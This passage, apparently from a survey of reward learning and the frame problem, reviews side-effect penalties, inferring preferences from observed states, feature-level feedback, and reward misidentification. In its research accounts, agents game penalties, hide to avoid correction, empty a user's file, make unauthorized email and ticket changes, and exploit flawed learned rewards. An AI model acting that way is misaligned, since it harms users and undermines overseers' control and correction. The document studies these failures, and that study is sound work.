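Only the first two outcomes match in the last two columns, so they are the only pair that differs in the coat with all else equal. It is raining in both, so wearing a coat is now a goal. A mirror-image description makes not wearing one a goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that whenever a preference reverses like this, some descriptions make a condition a goal and others make its opposite a goal, although the person's preferences are the same under every description.

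Dropping the phrase "all else equal" doesn't help. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) consider someone who prefers high-paying jobs to low-paying ones and short hours to long ones. Without the phrase, the first preference means that every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, so a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours. The second preference implies the reverse, so the person would have to think the two jobs equally good. Doyle and Wellman therefore keep the phrase and treat "equal" as a relation that somebody has to specify for each context.

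### Penalties for change

A more direct way to protect what a reward leaves out is to charge the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-c\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the robot's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty for breaking something is 10 points, a robot won't walk through a vase to save 1 point, but it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 50. The designer doesn't have to mention vases or eggs. However, the robot treats the two cases differently only because the rewards differ, so it would also break the vase if speed earned it 50 points.

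The obvious baseline for penalizing changes to the world is the state in which the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so some robots with this penalty took the dish off the belt. Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never done anything. But when robots earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction, some collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in that baseline.

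Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing for just that step. This method still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the driver's coffee anyway, so the penalty wouldn't discourage the driver from spilling it on the seats.

The measure of distance matters too. If $d$ depends only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline, any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach each possible state. Suppose a state is a list of which vases are intact. Breaking one vase rules out half of all states, a loss of 0.5. Breaking two gives a loss of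 0.75, and breaking a hundred gives almost 1. This penalty grows with the damage, although the first vase still adds more to it than the other ninety-nine combined.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure changes in how well the robot could pursue a set of other rewards. They penalize gains as well as losses, because a robot that hides to avoid correction increases what it can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also impede desirable changes. In their small grid environments, both measures avoided the bad behavior when combined with the step-by-step baseline.

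### Inferring what people have protected

These penalties rest on an unexplained assumption that the current state is worth preserving. Shah and colleagues justify it by pointing out that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives, so the room's state is already evidence of what they want. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody has been walking around it.

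Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this into a calculation:

1. Assume that Alice acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived, and that her reward was a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $\theta$. Assume also that she chose between actions as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with the total reward she could expect from each action as its score.
2. For a given $\theta$, add up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the state $s_0$ the robot sees:

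$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta).$$

3. Adjust $\theta$ to make $s_0$ more probable. Each possible past contributes to the adjustment in proportion to how likely it is, given $s_0$ and the current weights.
4. Combine the result with the reward the designer wrote, $\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the stated task.

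Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that she would have had an even chance of knocking the vase over on each crossing if she didn't care about it. The vase would then have survived with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If she cared a great deal, it would almost certainly have survived. Finding it intact is therefore about 1,000 times more likely if she cares. After a single crossing, the factor would be only 2. If the vase stood in a corner she never went near, it would have survived either way, so finding it intact would give no information about her preferences.

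Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid environments. They compared it with following the stated reward alone, with a penalty for any change in the features, and with a penalty for losing reachable states. The table shows which methods behaved as intended when the algorithm knew where Alice had started:

| Environment | Stated reward only | Penalty for changed features | Penalty for lost states | RLSP |
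|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in Alice's way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple collection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, full reward stated | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, only the door stated | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's way | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second environment, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's location was one of the features, so the robot penalized for changed features broke the train immediately to stop it from moving. RLSP gave no weight to the train's location because no preference about it helped explain what the robot saw.

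In the apple environment, the stated reward was zero, but two apples had appeared in a basket since Alice began. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples and kept picking them. In the battery environment, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, and one of two batteries was already gone. RLSP inferred that using batteries was acceptable, while both penalties counted it as a side effect. This is the clearest advantage of inferring preferences over penalizing change, because the right behavior required changing something nobody had mentioned.

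The far-away vase shows the corresponding weakness. It was not on any reasonable path from Alice's starting point to her goal, so RLSP gave it almost no weight, and the robot broke it on the way to the purple door. With either of the two penalties, the robot spared the vase, because the penalties don't depend on what Alice had a chance to do.

When Shah and colleagues instead had RLSP assume that Alice could have started anywhere, it avoided breaking the vase. Her shortest path from the purple door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase now counted as evidence that she cared about it. This is an improvement, but the evidence comes from journeys that Alice may never have made. With a known starting point, RLSP had inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, only because her likely paths crossed them. The same change removed this spurious preference.

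The results also depend on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too long, RLSP still tends to learn what to avoid, but it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps presumably didn't want apples very much.

### Beyond small grids

Shah and colleagues presented these environments as a proof of concept. The robot had an exact model of how its world worked, the designers wrote the list of features by hand, and the grids were small enough for the algorithm to account for every possible past.

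In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed the last restriction with a version called Deep RLSP. It uses neural networks to simulate plausible pasts backwards from the observed state, rather than adding up every past. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah running forward, it learned to run with a score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward. A simpler method, which rewarded any state resembling the snapshot, scored 6,466, but it failed to keep a pendulum upright and couldn't reproduce a cheetah balancing on one leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well.

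These experiments tested skill copying, so they provide little evidence about frame properties. Lindner and colleagues also reran the original grid environments with the handwritten features, and Deep RLSP succeeded wherever RLSP had. Nothing about the two door locations would have indicated to a network that they were important.

The algorithm can't work out the features for itself. A network free to invent features could give the observed state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, which would fit the evidence perfectly but be useless as a guide to what Alice values. Deep RLSP therefore learns its features separately, by compressing and reconstructing many other states. A single observed state can then help determine the weights on those features.

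By 2026, researchers were finding similar failures in language models that act on computers. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a script that would append one file to another, without adding the same text again if someone ran it twice. One agent prevented the repetition by emptying the source file. Across 150 tasks, agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed an average of 95% correctly, but only 37% both correctly and without the harm the test checked for. Chen and colleagues built the tasks by searching for small changes in wording that led weaker agents to do harm, so these figures don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

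### Wanted changes and neglected things

One objection to the default is that people often want things to change. RLSP handles this better than a penalty does, but the reward it infers usually favors the current state, while the stated task usually requires changing it. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the reward for the stated task. They suggest that a better method might separate the task Alice was performing from the conditions she was respecting, and keep only the conditions. Otherwise the robot might continue Alice's old task instead of doing the one she has just set.

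A second objection is that people leave things alone for reasons other than valuing them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. RLSP could allow for this if it were given information about how much effort cleaning takes and what else Bob had to do. Without that information, it could wrongly infer that Bob likes the mess.

The inference can also miss things that people value very highly. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP wouldn't infer this because people did nothing to put it there. Like the far-away vase, the oxygen would be there whether or not anyone cared about it, and a penalty for change would protect both.

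### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor had a deeper objection to the law of inertia, which applies equally to the default about values. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, logic can express this change concisely, so it doesn't reopen the technical frame problem. The difficulty is justifying the claim that most actions leave most things unchanged, because whether that is true depends on which properties someone counts.

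Whether a robot has kept things as they were depends on which properties are on its list. Goodman's term "grue" applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things from then on. When the date arrives, a robot that preserves the colour of emeralds leaves them alone, while one that preserves whether they are grue has to paint them blue.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. This was his answer to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue things before the date and green things after it. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterward, so their definition of "green" would mention a date.

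Formal versions of the law of inertia require someone to choose which properties they apply to. White's *The Frame Problem and Proof Semantics* discusses a version that carries a property forward from one moment to the next unless it is marked "noninertial". The designer has to decide which properties to include and which to mark.

Relative reachability has the same problem even though it counts states instead of features, because a state is only as detailed as its description. Suppose a robot can break a vase or a plate, and the description records only whether each is intact. Breaking either object makes two of the four possible states unreachable, so the penalty for each is 0.5. Now suppose the description also records which of nine places on a shelf the intact vase occupies, and the robot can move it freely between them. The vase has ten possible conditions and the plate has two, which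 makes 20 states. Breaking the plate still makes half of them unreachable, but breaking the vase leaves only 2 reachable, so the penalty for breaking the vase rises to 0.9, almost twice the penalty for breaking the plate.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others and learning the weights from human feedback, such as comparisons. This would correct the count, but the default would then depend on the kind of data whose gaps it was supposed to fill.

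### Whether human concepts supply the list

The usual reply to Fodor and Goodman is that nobody thinks in terms of fridgeons. People already divide the world into vases, doors, files and appointments, and a system that uses the same concepts can adopt their list. This is a good answer to the contrived examples, but the toy train's location is an ordinary property, and a robot broke the train to preserve it. The list also has to distinguish what should stay the same from what should change.

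*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a test of how far familiar concepts settle this. It describes 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and specifies which items and fields the user has authorized the agent to change in each. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, commenting on the linked internal ticket is a violation, even if it seems helpful.

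Three people who had not worked on the study then judged a sample of changes without seeing the official verdicts. A clear majority of them agreed on 78 changes, and the official boundary matched their verdict on 72 of those. This strongly supports the reply in a familiar setting, where people seem to share a sense of what a request covers. The judges reached no majority on other changes. The boundary also depends on policy. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, but only 7.6% did if we count only changes visible outside the organization.

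A system can understand the concepts in a task and still make changes that nobody authorized. All the models could tell an email from a ticket, yet 4.1% of their successful runs on clear requests included an unauthorized change. When the request was ambiguous, such as one to forward a message when two had the same subject line, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, although their instructions told them to ask. A stricter policy of confirming changes first reduced violations by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but it also lowered their task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

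## The view that people should be asked which features matter

On the fifth view, developers should ask people what they want while they are choosing between options, rather than waiting until a system is about to act. If labels leave out the reasons for a choice, the direct remedy is to collect the reasons too. A judge who adds "B gets the date wrong" rules out most of the explanations that would fit the label alone.

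### Asking why as well as which

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried this with driving styles. People watched two simulated drives and said which they preferred. They then picked the feature most responsible for that preference from a list of seven, which included speed and distance from other cars. This extra question is called a feature query. Basu and colleagues model the answer much as the Bradley-Terry model treats a choice:

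$$P(\text{names feature }k)=\frac{e^{\beta w_k|\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j|\phi_j(A)-\phi_j(B)|}},$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably people identify the right feature. They are likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and the two options differ a lot on it.

A few such answers can reveal something that no number of ordinary labels could. In the earlier example, the more accurate answer was always longer too, so the labels fitted any weights of the form $2-t$ on accuracy and $t$ on length. Suppose A leads by one unit on both, and $\beta$ is 1. The log-odds of naming accuracy rather than length are then

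$$(2-t)-t=2-2t,$$

which is exactly the formula for choosing a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one, the pair that the dataset lacked. Among people who name one of the two features, 88% would name accuracy if only accuracy mattered to them, and 12% would if only length did. The developer can therefore separate the two weights without any new pairs, provided that people know why they chose.

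Feature queries may also make the comparisons themselves more reliable. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated the reliability of people's choices at 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. At those values, people would choose the better of two drives half a point apart 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% of the time without. Part of the gain may have come from easier pairs, since the algorithm chose drives that differed on only a few features when a feature query would follow. In the main study, 10 students answered 20 questions of each type, and the algorithm learned one reward from each type for each student. The students then compared the resulting drives in 10 new situations and chose the drive based on feature queries 74% of the time.

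However, people can only name features they noticed. If asked for a reason, the judge in the warfarin example could not mention the assured tone or the drug interaction, and might say that ibuprofen usually works for them. Even someone who knew all their own reasons could report only the features that decided their choice, which may not be the ones relevant to the reward.

### Pragmatic Feature Preferences

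Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed a fuller method and tested it on an imaginary mushroom forager. They ask whether the forager prefers mushroom A or B, and then ask the same about single features, such as the size of A or the size of B. The loss used in training combines the two types of answer:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{options}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

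Here $L_{\text{options}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and $L_{\text{features}}$ applies the same formula to one feature at a time. Each answer about feature $k$ adds $-\log\sigma\big(r_k(\text{preferred})-r_k(\text{other})\big)$, where $r_k$ is the part of the score that comes from that feature. Peng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which weights the two losses equally. A forager who prefers A overall can now say that B is the better size.

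Peng and colleagues ask people to describe which features mattered to their choice, and also infer that any feature they don't mention was irrelevant. If so, swapping that feature between the two options shouldn't change the choice. Suppose each mushroom is described by two numbers, the first of which might be how poisonous it is, and someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number. The algorithm swaps the second number and keeps the label, which creates a new comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

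If both weights start at zero, training on the original pair changes them in proportion to $(-10,-1)$, which penalizes the second feature as well as the poison. The swapped pair changes them in proportion to $(-10,+1)$. Together the changes add up to $(-20,0)$, which penalizes only the poison. For any value of the first weight, the two pairs together fit best when the second weight is zero, so swapping amounts to telling the learner that unmentioned features have no weight.

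If a person doesn't mention five features and the two options differ on all five, the algorithm can swap any combination of them, which turns one human label into 32. Peng and colleagues considered also giving these features values that neither option had. They chose to swap only the values in the pair because they cautiously assumed that a feature that didn't matter to this choice might still matter elsewhere. But their reward model is linear, so lowering a feature's weight because of one pair lowers it for every other pair too.

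In the mushroom experiments, each mushroom had six features, such as color and smell, and a computer answered the questions perfectly. The full method needed fewer pairs to learn an accurate reward than a method that used only comparisons. It also did better than versions that used only the feature-level answers or only the swaps, and its advantage was greatest when few of the features mattered. A second experiment used people's written descriptions of preferences among flights with eight features, including price and airline. One was "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Averaged over 20 reward functions, the full method again needed fewer pairs than the comparison-only method.

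Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and gave each of three groups of 12 a different type of question. Each person answered 30 questions, and the full method again learned fastest. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms ($p=0.02$), and they took longer ($p=0.03$). The group that did all this and also wrote descriptions showed neither difference, which is odd because they had more to do. With only 12 people per group, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the extra questions take little effort.

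A more important limitation is that the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they were given, which is easier than working out their own. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or size as such. Swapping features is also hard with text, since nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two answers.

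When people give reasons in free text, designers don't need a fixed list of features. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task the larger cube was always red, so color predicted the label just as well as size. The researchers then swapped the colors. An ordinary reward model ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, and one that used reasons through a method adapted from Peng and colleagues ranked 62% correctly. Hwang and colleagues' own method reached 82%. It converts the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the model's internal representation and trains the model to account for the choice by differences along that direction. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it still reached 78%.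 Software generated all the labels and reasons, so the experiment tests what a learner can do with good reasons, but not whether people would supply them.

### Inferences that people can read and edit

Recognizing a reason may be easier than producing one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, therefore show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it. The inferences have to be in ordinary language, which requires a short list of meaningful dimensions. Their procedure for finding one has five steps:

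1. Sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Have a language model write reasons for choosing each option.
3. Have it condense these reasons into a small number of dimensions, each with a name and two described ends. For moral dilemmas, one dimension is privacy, which runs from "Public" to "Private".
4. Have it judge which of two options is higher on each dimension, and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the judgments.
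5. Find the direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers that best predicts each dimension's scores.

A person's preferences then become ten weights instead of 4,096. After each choice, the person sees up to three inferences, on the dimensions where the two options differ most, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants could only keep or remove an inference. Others could move it along a five-point scale, which for movies ran from preferring to skip something to loving it. The algorithm averages these responses into a set of weights $\bar\theta$ and fits the final weights $\theta$ by minimizing

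$$L_{\text{choices}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets how far to trust the edits relative to the choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. The table gives the change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points. The first row compares the ten dimensions with ten random directions, and the other rows show what the edits added to the ten dimensions.

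| | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Moving inferences along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from starting with a good list of dimensions rather than from people's edits. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. Even in the best case, the edits added less than one correct prediction per 20 choices, and they helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from.

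Even these gains depended on choosing $\mu$ by cross-validation after the experiments. With the values used during the experiments, which gave the edits more weight, the gains for moral dilemmas were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and only the first was statistically significant. For movies they were 0.1 and 0.5 points, and neither was significant. People's edits contained some information, but the live system gave them too much weight.

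Participants nevertheless preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every group. Those who kept or removed inferences about movies had a strong preference, averaging 1.07 on a six-point scale centered on zero, even though their edits had not improved accuracy. Someone's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices better. The method may also be harder to apply to chatbots. Neither experiment used language-model answers, and fifteen dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between such answers, whereas ten captured 15% for moral dilemmas.

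### Starting from stated objectives

All these methods begin with a pair of options, so people give reasons only where the options differ. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with the task itself. Someone who wants a car to drive them to work might list avoiding traffic, avoiding construction and driving smoothly. The designer asks why each item matters and learns that avoiding traffic and construction both save time, while driving smoothly keeps passengers comfortable. The designer keeps asking why until the answers are things the person wants for their own sake, then chooses a measure for each, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

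The next step is to remove redundant measurements, using a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable can be left out if the selected ones already account for all its direct causes. An algorithm finds the cheapest set that accounts for everything the designer cares about.

The designer uses comparisons only at the end, to set the weights, and makes up the options to be as informative as possible. Suppose getting to work ten minutes sooner is worth somewhere between nothing and $40 to the passenger. The designer asks whether they would pay $20 for it, then $10 or $30 depending on the answer, and so on. Five answers narrow the range to a width of $1.25. For a given precision, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features, $n$.

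Shi and Knox report no experiments, and the method takes every answer as final. If the passenger would pay $38 but answers the first question wrongly, the estimate can never rise above $20, however carefully they answer the rest. Still, the method largely solves the recurring problem of an objective's weight staying unknown because the data never varied that objective. Once somebody has listed an objective, the designer can make up pairs that differ on it.

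### Changing the question

Developers can also influence which features decide a label by rewording the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game, in which each move loses a point, each coin gains one, and reaching the goal gains 50, and then showed them short clips of play. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, while another makes three moves toward the goal. The first scores 0 within the clip and the second scores −3. But the first vehicle now has to drive back, so moving toward the goal is the better decision.

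One group of nine people was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third group of nine was asked which path reflected better decision-making. Asking about immediate outcomes moved the labels slightly but significantly toward the points scored within the clip. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how well they matched good decisions. In a version with randomly connected tunnels, the researchers asked another group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where each path was likely to lead. Instead, the labels moved significantly toward matching the quality of the decisions.

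These effects are small and hard to predict, but everyone had learned the same rules and scores, so the differences came from how people answered, not from what was valuable in the game. A label is an answer to a particular question, and "Which do you prefer?" leaves people to decide what to judge. Explicit training had a stronger effect, but focusing people on a feature helps only if it is the right feature. When the researchers taught people to add up the points in each clip, their labels followed that rule much more closely, yet the reward learned from those labels was worse than the one learned from untrained people's labels.

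### Two readings of silence

Peng and colleagues treat a feature that nobody mentions as unimportant. The default of leaving things alone treats it as something to preserve. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) follows the second reading when it describes side effects as changes to features that the user "does not expect or desire to be changed". The two readings can give opposite instructions. Suppose Alice compares two clips of her household robot and says she prefers the first because it is faster:

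| Pair | Chosen path | Rejected path |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice saw | Fast, vase intact | Slow, vase broken |
| After swapping the vase | Fast, vase broken | Slow, vase intact |

Alice didn't mention the vase, so the algorithm adds the second row to the training data as though she had chosen it. The new label implies that she cares more about speed than about the vase, which she never said. With both rows, the best-fitting weight on the vase is zero, so the vase loses the protection it would have had under the default of leaving things alone.

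But swapping can also correct a mistake. If Alice had chosen a fast path that broke the vase over a slow one that didn't, again because of the speed, ordinary training would partly attribute her choice to the breakage, and the robot would learn to prefer broken vases. Adding the swapped pair brings the weight back up to zero. Swapping is therefore fairly safe when the chosen option was worse on the unmentioned feature, because the person has shown that they would accept the loss, whereas if the chosen option was better, swapping relies on the assumption that they would.

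A stated reason can also be treated as the main reason for a choice rather than the only one. Hwang and colleagues keep a separate part of the score for whatever the stated reason overlooks. The strict version of their method requires this part to be equal for the two options, while a looser version lets it differ as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the choice. The strict version worked better with the cubes, where size was always the reason. When the reasons varied and the background color was misleading, the looser version ranked 79% and 90% of pairs correctly on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict one. When people have several reasons but give only one, it seems better to allow for the others.

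The preserving reading is also limited because it needs an earlier state to preserve. The vase was in the room before the robot moved, but a new poem about a goldfish has no earlier version whose length or rhyme scheme should stay the same. The two readings therefore conflict most for systems that act on things people already have, such as rooms, files and calendars.

### When both options are the same

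Swapping has no effect on a feature that is equal in both options. After a swap, the difference on feature $k$ changes sign:

$$\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)\;\longrightarrow\;\phi_k(B)-\phi_k(A).$$

If the difference was zero, it stays zero after the swap, and the weight $w_k$ cancels out as before. For example, if the vase is intact in both of Alice's clips, swapping it reproduces the original pair, so Alice's silence gives the algorithm no evidence about the vase.

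The other methods have the same gap. In Basu and colleagues' formula, a feature that doesn't differ between the options contributes $e^0=1$ whatever its weight, so the answer can't reveal that weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show people inferences about the dimensions on which the options differ most, and a dimension that never comes up has a value of zero in $\bar\theta$. An inference that someone removes also counts as zero, even if they removed it because the opposite was true. The bolder version of swapping, which Peng and colleagues decided against, would be worse than uninformative here. It could add a broken vase to the chosen clip and keep Alice's label, which would imply that she wouldn't mind losing the vase, even though it was never in danger in the clips she compared.

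Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat missing information differently. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, such as a person guiding it as it carries a cup of coffee. If the person was careless about how close the cup came to people, that distance might be irrelevant, or the person might have been concentrating on keeping the cup away from a laptop. The method sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's assessment of what the task involves. It starts the weights of irrelevant features near zero but assumes nothing about the poorly taught ones, then asks people to compare options that differ on them. In simulations, the robot's results after five questions were on average 13% better than with a standard method. The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure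 about. In a study with 12 people, both the sorting and these explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, although the researchers supplied the correct sorting and told participants the task's four objectives.

Directing people to one feature has drawbacks. In the simulations, answers that considered only the poorly taught feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others, and learning eventually stalled or went backward in several settings. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves.

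### What goes without saying

People leave out what is obvious as well as what is trivial. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone explaining why they chose a flight wouldn't add that they want the plane to land safely. The more widely people share a concern, the less reason they have to mention it, so we learn least from their silence about some of the things they value most.

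The following figures are invented, but they show how far silence can mislead:

| Type of feature | Share of all features | Chance of going unmentioned | Share of unmentioned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 60% | 95% | 79% |
| Important but not obvious | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Important and obvious | 10% | 90% | 13% |

If people don't mention a feature, the probability that it is trivial rises from 60% to 79%. But about a fifth of unmentioned features still matter, and most of those are the obvious ones. Setting the weight of every unmentioned feature to zero would usually be right for mushrooms, where a mistake does little harm. For a robot that can break things, the harm from rare mistakes could easily outweigh the time saved by not asking.

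More descriptions of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, because people would still leave out the obvious. A follow-up question might correct it. If the robot asks Alice whether she would still choose the fast path if it broke the vase, she can answer at once, and the robot doesn't have to choose between the two readings of her silence. But the robot can't ask about everything it might disturb. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes an approach that tries to minimize regret when selecting a limited number of features to ask about. This is sensible when the robot already has a list of candidate features and some idea of how bad a wrong guess about each would be. Alice couldn't supply either in advance without naming the things she left out because they seemed obvious.

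## Does predicting people's choices well show that the right features were learned?

The five views disagree on this question. Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of labels kept out of training that it predicts correctly. If high accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned the features that matter, comparisons may be enough. But if a model can predict choices well for the wrong reasons, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as people's stated reasons or a default about what to leave alone.

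One reason for doubt is that held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. A spurious feature that accompanied the relevant one in training will then accompany it in the test too. If the two features favor different options in only 2% of pairs, a reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong can still be 98% accurate.

The held-out labels also come from the same judges as the training labels, and those judges still overlook the same things. In the version of the warfarin example where 65% of judges chose ibuprofen, a reward model that had learned to reward an assured tone would predict 65% of the labels correctly, while one that had learned the judges' considered judgment would predict only 35%.

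### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong behavior

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic test of whether training on accurate reward models also produces good behavior. The study used three simulated robot tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A computer labeled the comparisons using a known reward, so human blind spots could not affect the labels.

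To get recordings of varying quality, they replaced from none to all of a competent robot's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 labels, and fitted a reward model to these labels. They then trained new robots on the model's scores and compared these robots with others trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
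|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the less successful robots higher than the robots trained on the true reward. The training algorithm had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward penalizes the distance $|x|$, but the learned reward in effect penalizes $x$ itself. The two are identical when the spoon is in front of the face, and in most of the recordings it approached the mouth from there. When the spoon is ten centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward subtracts a penalty for that distance, while the learned reward adds a bonus of the same size. So the robot moved the spoon toward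 the back of the person's head.

The reaching robot exploited a much weaker correlation. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm at the target. But it also gave a small bonus for joint speed, because speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. The new robot folded its arm and spun it far faster than in the recordings, until the bonus outweighed the loss from missing the target. A weight too small to affect predictions can dominate the reward once a system is free to push the feature to extremes.

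Too little data may explain some of the failures, since all 52,326 labels follow from one ranking of 324 recordings, which can hold at most about 2,240 bits. More recordings did help with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 40 recordings to 44% with 120 and 60% with 324. In the reaching task, however, success rose only from 4% to 10%, and the robots' average true reward fell from −13 to −43 while held-out accuracy improved from 94% to 97%. In a fourth task, where a simulated cheetah had to run forward, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

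### Irrelevant inputs, missing inputs and noisy labels

Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward. For the reaching robot, these included the joint angles and speeds. The robot performed much better without them, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, so a correct list of features is not always enough. The spoon's position was relevant, but the reward model had learned the wrong function of it.

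The scratching task was harder still. Contact counts as scratching only if the tool has moved far enough since the last contact and isn't pressing too hard. The reward model's inputs included all the measurements needed to compute this, but it didn't learn to do so even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

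Leaving out a relevant input caused a different failure. When the reward model had no information about the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing input harmed the learned reward, not the robot's ability to do the task.

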